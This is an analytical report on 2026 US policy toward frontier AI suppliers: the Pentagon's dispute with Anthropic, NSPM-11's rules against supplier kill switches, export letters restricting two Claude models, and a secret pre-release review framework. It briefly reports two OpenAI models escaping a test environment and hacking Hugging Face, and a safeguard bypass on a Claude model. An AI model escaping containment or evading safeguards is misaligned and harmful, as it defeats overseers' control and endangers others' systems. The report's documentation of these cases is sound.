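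The majority answered that somebody has to weigh the risks of a new technology, and that the job belongs to "the President and the Secretary of War", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judges know less than the Pentagon about military needs, but deference works best when officials have considered the alternatives, and the Pentagon's records don't discuss any. If courts accept an unsupported statement that nothing milder would work, the requirement to consider milder measures will do little to restrain officials.

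### The removal of Claude and the rehearing petition

Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully, and the § 4713 designation remained in force. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System. Lin's August ruling still protects Anthropic's business with most civilian agencies from Trump's order.

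On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for important parts of its interpretation, although Congress's own words show that Congress had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and none involved a company supplying AI to an army at war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction had been on hold in California, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit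 ruled.

A victory would let Anthropic compete for defence work again and make it easier for contractors to use Claude, but it would not require the Pentagon to buy the model or accept the two prohibitions. Since June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has also directed agencies to buy AI on terms that prevent suppliers from switching it off.

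## June 2026: Purchasing rules that stop suppliers from switching systems off

On 5 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were undecided, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies new instructions on buying and using AI. The memorandum names no company, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, had no doubt that it came from the Anthropic dispute. He thought it could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost in court, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

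### The ban on switching off

The central clause requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no outsider can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a contract alone cannot satisfy it. A contract can forbid a supplier to close the Pentagon's account and make it pay damages if it does, but with remote access the supplier could still do so. To remove that ability, the government needs a copy of the weights on machines the supplier cannot reach, and software that runs without an outside licence check. According to Judge Lin's findings, Claude already worked in much this way on the Pentagon's classified networks. The clause would have addressed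 the fear of a kill switch but not the dispute over permitted uses.

It is less clear whether the rules allow trained refusals. If a model declines a lawful request, its maker has arguably prevented a use. On that reading, no leading model complies, since all of them refuse something. The memorandum also calls for "steerable" systems, meaning ones whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives. To shape a model this way, an agency needs either the right and the skill to retrain the weights, or a supplier willing to do it.

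The clause gives the government a veto over changes to a system. It does not help when a supplier stops making changes, because it does not oblige anyone to repair a system, send engineers or deliver the next model.

### Several suppliers, penalties and protection from theft

Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. They may also adapt open-source systems, or build their own where commercial ones are unsuitable. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that, even apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading model changes every month. A second supplier protects a user if one company refuses a request or falls behind, but it helps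 much less if both companies' models run in the same data centre.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. Officials could already terminate a contract for default, when a supplier has broken it, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the work, but the president now tells them to use these powers against such companies. An agency that needs one of these companies can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Freedberg linked the waiver to the National Security Agency, which reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos.

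The law firm Crowell & Moring says in a client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the penalty applies to companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself is vaguer, since it does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses" or define how many incidents make a pattern. The firm expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements, but until they do, suppliers can only guess what to avoid.

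Agencies also had until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect leading models. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage mock attacks and strengthen data centres, which makes model weights harder to steal. The memorandum also mentions distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Guards and vetting do little against this because the rival can use ordinary accounts, which the company has to tell apart from those of real customers.

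Other tasks were due by 3 September, including a revised directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for secure computing facilities with a test range. It is unclear which deadlines the agencies met.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 revoked President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a pair of essays by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policies themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Horowitz's view fits the plans for buying commercial AI and building secure computing, which both presidents wanted, but the safeguards changed much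 more.

Biden's framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum risk-management practices. The civil-liberties group EPIC objects that Trump replaced it with nothing comparable (EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law, but gives agencies few instructions for meeting these requirements. EPIC also worries that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have rights too. The same sentence requires respect for the Constitution, so the wording may not reduce anyone's rights, but it could still influence the detailed rules that agencies write.

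Dario Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have satisfied him. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the memorandum but says it does not settle who decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the limits into law.

Nguyen defends the rest of the memorandum by arguing that the government depends on a technology it cannot replicate or easily abandon, so it has to gain leverage as a customer. It can offer suppliers large contracts and help with security, threaten to end those contracts, and keep several rival suppliers ready. He also approves of moving tests inside the national security agencies and making contracts conditional on passing them. Under Biden, developers had voluntarily submitted their models to a civilian body. Rocco also welcomed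 the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from an outside advocacy group.

Horowitz asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies, and doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the language on accountability. Crowell & Moring's lawyers worry about a planned "strategic reserve" of private AI experts who would help the government when needed. The memorandum does not set out the terms on which officials could use a company's staff and proprietary knowledge. Joining the reserve might become an unwritten condition of winning contracts.

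### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon had started buying from several companies before the memorandum. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were to deploy their technology on two types of network, one for information up to the secret level and one for highly restricted data, Federal News Network reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

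The eight companies offer the Pentagon fewer than eight interchangeable models. Amazon and Oracle are on the list mainly as cloud companies, and Nvidia is best known for chips, though it also publishes an open-weight model called Nemotron. Reflection had not released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the agreements. Warren asked for information the Pentagon had not published: the full contract terms, whether all eight companies had the same terms, and how the Pentagon compares rival models for a particular task.

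Adding a supplier can take a long time even for less sensitive work. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified AI tools, with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and said other models would follow soon. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Security testing of ChatGPT took up months of that time (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

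A choice of models also does not guarantee useful tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other programs or to an inbox. The official also said it was impossible to build agents there, but the War Department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, after the Pentagon renamed its AI office, experts urged it to publish the kind of information the old office had supplied.

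### A design for replaceable models

Wei and Shu, who published their definition of "decision sovereignty" three months before the memorandum, propose a technical answer to the same problem. They argue that even a supplier that isn't hostile can change what an army can do by updating its product or revising its terms, so they want the state to own the software that sits between the models and the commanders.

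The design has six layers. The right-hand column applies them to an invented system that looks for military vehicles in drone video.

| Layer | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Records where data came from and how reliable it is | Labels a video with its time, place and camera |
| Models | Analyse the data | Model A lists possible military vehicles |
| Orchestration | Chooses a model, puts its answers in a common format and selects a fallback | Sends the video to model B if A is unavailable |
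| Constraints and review | Applies the state's rules and sends cases to human reviewers | Requires a second analyst for any vehicle near a hospital |
| Authorisation | Requires approval from a designated person | A commander accepts or rejects the proposed target |
| Audit and rollback | Keeps records and allows a return to an earlier version | Logs the model, its version, the rules applied and who approved |

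Suppliers provide only the models, and no model can start an attack by itself. Allies could use different models and still work together if they shared formats for rules, records and approvals.

The paper proposes a design but reports no test of it. Wei and Shu leave it to future research to measure how well a system survives losing a model. The paper withholds the internal methods as trade secrets, so nobody else can build the same system and test it. Shu works at an institute named after the design, the Energetic Paradigm.

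The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is already similar to the orchestration layer, but Palantir supplies it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that users who build applications in Maven choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. As changing models inside Maven becomes easier, the Pentagon depends more on Maven itself. NSPM-11's ban on switching systems off covers any "commercial entity", so it should also apply to Palantir.

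### Replacing model A

Suppose model A's supplier withdraws and the army switches the drone-video system to model B. The orchestration layer converts B's answers into the usual format, so the screens look the same.

Each model gives a confidence score, and under the army's rules a vehicle that scores above 0.9 skips the second analyst. Suppose 200 vehicles a day score above 0.9. If model A is right about 95 percent of them, the first analyst receives 10 false targets a day. If model B is overconfident and right about only 80 percent, the analyst receives 40, even though the software works and the log is correct. The same score can mean different levels of accuracy for the two models, even in a common format, so the army has to test B and set a new threshold.

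Checking for rare mistakes requires far more testing. To be 95 percent confident that B mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a military vehicle, the army needs B to classify about 3,000 independent test images of ambulances without error. (If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of no errors in 3,000 images would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.) The images also have to show terrain and weather like those of the campaign and come from similar cameras. The army could do this testing in advance on a standby model, but would have to repeat much of it for each new version.

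B may also refuse requests that A accepted. State-owned software can only add refusals of its own or pass the request to another model, and cannot make B answer.

The army also loses any improvement it made by training A further on its own labelled videos, because that improvement is in A's weights. It can train B on the same videos if it kept them and has the right to alter B, but then it must test the result again. Instructions that staff refined for A may work badly with B.

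Staff also have to adjust to a new model. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she feared a period of greater "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. People who have learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes may miss the different ones its successor makes.

The Pentagon itself took about seven months to replace Claude. In March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, nine days after the Pentagon's deadline, Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier and that about 90 percent of the work was done. Several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in early October, including for operations against Iran. A former official said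 such systems are not "plug and play" and are painful to remove, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese account of the BBC's report.

Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but his company sells the ability to switch models, so he has an interest in saying this. Michael reported that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but neither preference nor speed measures how often a model is wrong. Even if Sankar is right, the Pentagon made this change with Claude still running while it prepared the successors. An army that lost a model overnight would have to do the same testing and retraining without the old model.

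## June to November 2026: US control over who may use the newest models

NSPM-11 set the terms on which US agencies buy AI. Three days before he signed it, President Trump signed an executive order on what AI companies might voluntarily show the government before anyone else could use their newest models. But by the end of June, the government had used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had agreed to hold back another at officials' request.

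### The order of 2 June

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the model's hacking abilities prompted the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure use the model to repair their own weaknesses before everyone else gets access.

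The order counts the 30 days back from the date a model goes to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. King & Spalding's legal summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describes the 30 days as a period before public release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

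Both texts rejected that idea. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because oversight would chill free speech and innovation. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that the administration had conceded very little with the disclaimer, since the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute authorising it.

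The disclaimer is also limited to its own section, and a later clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released shortly before. It was an is-informed letter, which Commerce had used in 2022 to stop chip sales to China. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records of the government's AI reviews. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. Its report, republished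 by Nigeria's News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

American citizens and permanent residents were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these establishes whether a programmer in Chicago is American or Canadian. A single corporate account may also serve thousands of employees.

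The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated a defence ministry in Berlin better than one in Warsaw. Lutnick's letter made no such distinction, and any ministry that used Fable remotely lost access that evening. An air-gapped copy would have kept working, but Anthropic would have needed a licence to deliver the next version.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. He said no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

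### The government's security case

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Those safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from using the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Sacks compared the result of bypassing them to a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

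If this is accurate, the government had good reason to move fast. Attackers with such a model could break into many systems before the owners patched them, and suspending the attackers' accounts afterwards would not undo the damage. An ordinary regulation takes months to write, and officials could not publish their evidence without telling attackers where to look. Amazon, which gave the warning, was also a credible source. It has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating.

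There is also a reasonable argument for a worldwide ban. A Chinese or Russian intelligence officer can open an account in a friendly country under a false name, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. The government could still act because a shutdown could cut off every user while the weights remained on Anthropic's computers. Dario Amodei had himself written that month that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

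Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the tester had found a narrow method that exposed a handful of minor flaws, all of which the government already knew about. It also said other public models could find the same flaws. One of those models was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, publicly celebrated the order. His reaction encouraged suspicion that the government was punishing the company. The public evidence does not establish how serious the bypass was.

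Even if the government described the danger correctly, the order was poorly suited to it. A way around a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. They lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them may have been the people best able to repair the safeguards. A temporary order to take the model offline until Anthropic had fixed it would have made more sense. The Commerce Secretary had power over exports, but no statute clearly authorized him to issue such an order.

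### Partial exemption and withdrawal

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports that Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes the recipients as major American companies and government agencies, but the government did not publish their names or say how it had chosen them.

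The letter praised Anthropic for "significant progress" and noted that the company had committed to work with the government on standards and future releases. It did not explain how Anthropic had dealt with the bypass.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said the Bureau had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The worldwide shutdown of Fable had lasted 18 days. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Anthropic's commitments bound only Anthropic, so other developers learned nothing about what the government would expect of them.

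### The legal authorities

Lutnick's first letter cited one provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one of the Export Administration Regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Several other texts bear on whether these two provisions were enough.

| Text | What it provides | Bearing on the June order |
|---|---|---|
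| 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | Not limited to particular countries, but there must be a technology and an export |
| 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) | Letters requiring a licence for specific exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia | Allows a private letter to one company, but is aimed at a few countries |
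| Commerce Department opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 | Remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands | Against the order |
| Remote Access Security Act, a bill | Would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items | Suggests that Commerce lacks this power now |
| 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 | Exempts published technology and software | A possible defence for Fable |

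### Is a model "technology"?

American export law treats information, such as the blueprint of a jet engine, as technology if somebody needs it to develop, produce or use a particular item. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit this definition better than anything else about a model, because they are the model itself. But customers with remote access never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign engineers but almost none of its customers.

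Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before claimed that a model itself was controlled technology. The definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before systems like Claude existed. The letter also did not identify the item for which Fable and Mythos supplied the necessary information, which makes the definition hard to apply.

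Rozenshtein offers a way to fill this gap. If a model gives someone the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be technology, and sending it to a foreigner would plainly release it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help to make. Most answers would not qualify as technology anyway. The theory might justify making Anthropic block certain requests from foreigners, but gives little reason to stop a Canadian from using Fable to draft a legal brief.

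In June, Commerce technically still had a control on the weights of leading closed models because it had not yet repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Relying on that control would have meant reviving part of a policy the administration had publicly condemned, and the control would not have covered remote access.

### Is remote access an export?

The government's position is weakest on whether use over a network counts as an export. In three opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export unless technology or source code goes with it. The opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and cloud companies had built their businesses on them.

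The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion, because they apply only when someone "releases" technology. In 2016 the Bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one, because it reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable sends text and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

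The government's best reply is that a customer can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, and that someone who can extract the technology this way has arguably received it. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers copy its models like this. The Harvard essay counters with the Bureau's treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with much labour, work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is convincing for a customer who asks a few hundred questions but less so for a network of accounts that asks millions. The order did not distinguish between the two.

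An agency may change its interpretation of the law, and advisory opinions bind it less than a statute does, but it would normally have to explain the change. The Bureau also seems not to have applied its new reading to other products. Its November rule on rented chips did not treat remote use as an export.

Congress has been considering whether to give the Bureau the power to control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think the Bureau needs new authority to do this. The bill is evidence that the Bureau lacks the power, but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

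The exception for published material might cover Fable. It applies to software that a company has disseminated widely, and Fable was on general sale. Anthropic had not published the weights, which seems to count against the exception. But if giving a customer access releases the model, Anthropic had released Fable to the public before the letter arrived, which looks a lot like publication. If access reveals too little to count as publication, it is hard to see how it reveals enough to count as an export. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which was not meant for general use.

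### Can a rule about military intelligence cover the whole world?

The regulation Lutnick cited is meant for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner on that basis "without precedent".

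The regulation allows the Bureau to require a licence for specific exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has usually written such letters about particular customers. A letter that covers everyone outside the United States, and most foreigners inside it, does not seem specific. The obvious justification for covering so many people is that users of an online service can open false accounts, so a buyer in Canada may be an officer in Beijing. That justification is especially weak for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because the company knew who they were and could have vetted them individually.

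The 2018 statute is more promising because its interim controls need not be limited to particular countries. But the same section of the Act sets up a process in which several agencies together identify the emerging technologies that deserve control, and Kessler testified that no interagency review took place. It is therefore unclear who identified these two models, and when. The department may have an answer, but it has not given one publicly.

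Sanctions law may not have served the government any better. The Treasury already uses a statute on economic emergencies to ban certain cloud services to Russia, so the statute can cover online services. But it exempts "informational materials" from control, and these may well include a chatbot's answers. According to the Harvard essay, an existing emergency order on information technology would also be a poor basis for an export ban on Canadians, because it deals with imports and foreign adversaries.

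Together, the arguments suggest that Commerce could probably have controlled Anthropic's weights if it had done so properly, but probably lacked the power to forbid remote access. Three days after the order, before the text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The later commentators, who knew which provisions Lutnick had cited, were more doubtful.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

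Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked for an emergency injunction. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the department's powers. All of Legion's software developers work in Canada except its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, who had learned of the directive when Fable stopped working in the middle of a project.

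A week later the government withdrew the directive. Legion regained access and dropped the case, as Rothrock (2026) told the court in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, filed in Protect Democracy's later suit. No judge ruled on any of the legal questions.

Rothrock's statement also shows how a withdrawal affects a business that depends on a model. Legion tunes its software to the habits of a particular model, so changing to another takes weeks. The company had four large projects under way with Fable. If it had already launched a product that relied on the model, the order would have taken that product offline while lawyers were working to court deadlines. Afterwards Rothrock had to consider moving engineers from new products to building fallbacks, including models that run on Legion's own machines. The order had inconvenienced him, and he was giving evidence for a group that wanted the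 government's records, but armies that depend on one model have reason to consider the same precautions.

In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also questioned Lutnick about his action, which they said appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Because the law exempts most export decisions from court review, questions from Congress are one of the few checks on them.

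### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to let everyone use the model at once, but instead gave a preview to what it called "a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it.

No public order backed the request. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. The company presented the preview as the best way to get to a wider release while officials worked out a repeatable procedure. On 8 July, 12 days after the announcement, the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

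Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. This is likely but hard to prove, because OpenAI had government contracts to protect and might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse required by the June order, in which agencies and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The same week CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could have early access to the newest models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own early-access programmes. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the report. Both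 statements could be true, because officials might choose who gets a model first without formally approving its release, but a developer waiting for their agreement would notice little difference.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

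People who attended briefings the next day described parts of it to Axios. It applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the government stores the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible. The officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, because testing an early version may reveal little about the finished one.

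Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a strange exemption because a dangerous open model is much harder to withdraw than a closed one. The risk is smaller as long as open models stay several months behind in cyber operations, because the government will usually have had a chance to test a closed model of similar ability first. The framework doesn't affect an armed force that runs downloaded weights, but one that rents a closed model may have to wait for each new version. It is unclear whether any foreign government can become a trusted partner.

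In September, Axios reported that the participating companies that had seen the framework were essentially relying on memory for its rules. It also reported that the framework has no procedure for companies to tell the public about incidents that a model causes before release. In July, OpenAI had disclosed such an incident, in which two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

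Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI, the government's main testing centre, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect. The reviews had been another source of information for the public.

### The request for the text

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Later that month, it and the government agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

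The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It refused despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index of withheld records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

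The government cited three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information that a different statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The first is surprising because in August an official had described the framework as unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. Someone may have classified it later, or it may contain a few classified passages, such as the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". The exemption for internal communications also fits poorly, since the document was finished and officials had shown it to outside companies. A court could examine these points, but by mid-November the text was still secret.

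### Is this licensing without a statute?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, and makes the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that the steps together let the president set the standards for a new model, choose its first users and decide when the public gets it, although no single step created a licence. He also argues that companies will treat later requests as orders because they saw what happened to Anthropic when it refused one.

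The administration's critics on the right agree with much of this. When Trump signed the June order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would lead to compulsory approval in practice (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the secrecy conflicted with the rule of law. Agreement among groups that usually disagree about regulation makes it less likely that the charge is merely partisan.

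A licensing system normally forbids an activity, authorizes someone to permit it, and punishes people who do it without permission. The three episodes fit this description to very different degrees.

| | Legal ban | Who could permit use or release | Penalty for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes, on access by foreigners | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | None made public | The administration, informally | None stated |
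| Models under the August framework | None known | Officials from several agencies review them | None known |

"De facto" is too weak for Anthropic's case, because the letter imposed an actual licence requirement with legal penalties, though it lasted less than three weeks. The phrase fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for agreement that it had no known legal duty to obtain. The claim about the framework itself is harder to judge while the text is secret. If a developer declined a review and released a powerful model without consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary, but an unexplained export letter soon after the release would be good evidence against it.

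Defenders of flexible review reasonably argue that a threshold written into law by Congress could be out of date before it took effect, because new models appear several times a year. Fixed public tests also encourage companies to design products that fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. A classified test is harder to game and does not reveal to attackers which abilities worry the government most. When companies grant access voluntarily, officials can examine a model without a long legal fight, and trusted partners gain time to repair their systems.

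These are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret and to let officials revise them quickly, but not to keep the public from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can challenge it. The Bureau changed its chip rules within a year of issuing them and published the formulas and thresholds both times. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed security tests classified but publish a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could add a technical description of the worrying models to a control list category meant for new technologies. Either approach would apply to every company whose model met the criteria, making it harder to single one out.

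The possibility of favouritism is the strongest reason to prefer published rules. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, gives early access to a new model to one political party's national committee but not the other's. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like this, but outsiders could not detect it under the present arrangement. Rothrock complains that he cannot find out whether his competitors are among the hundred or so organisations that reportedly get early access, or how to apply.

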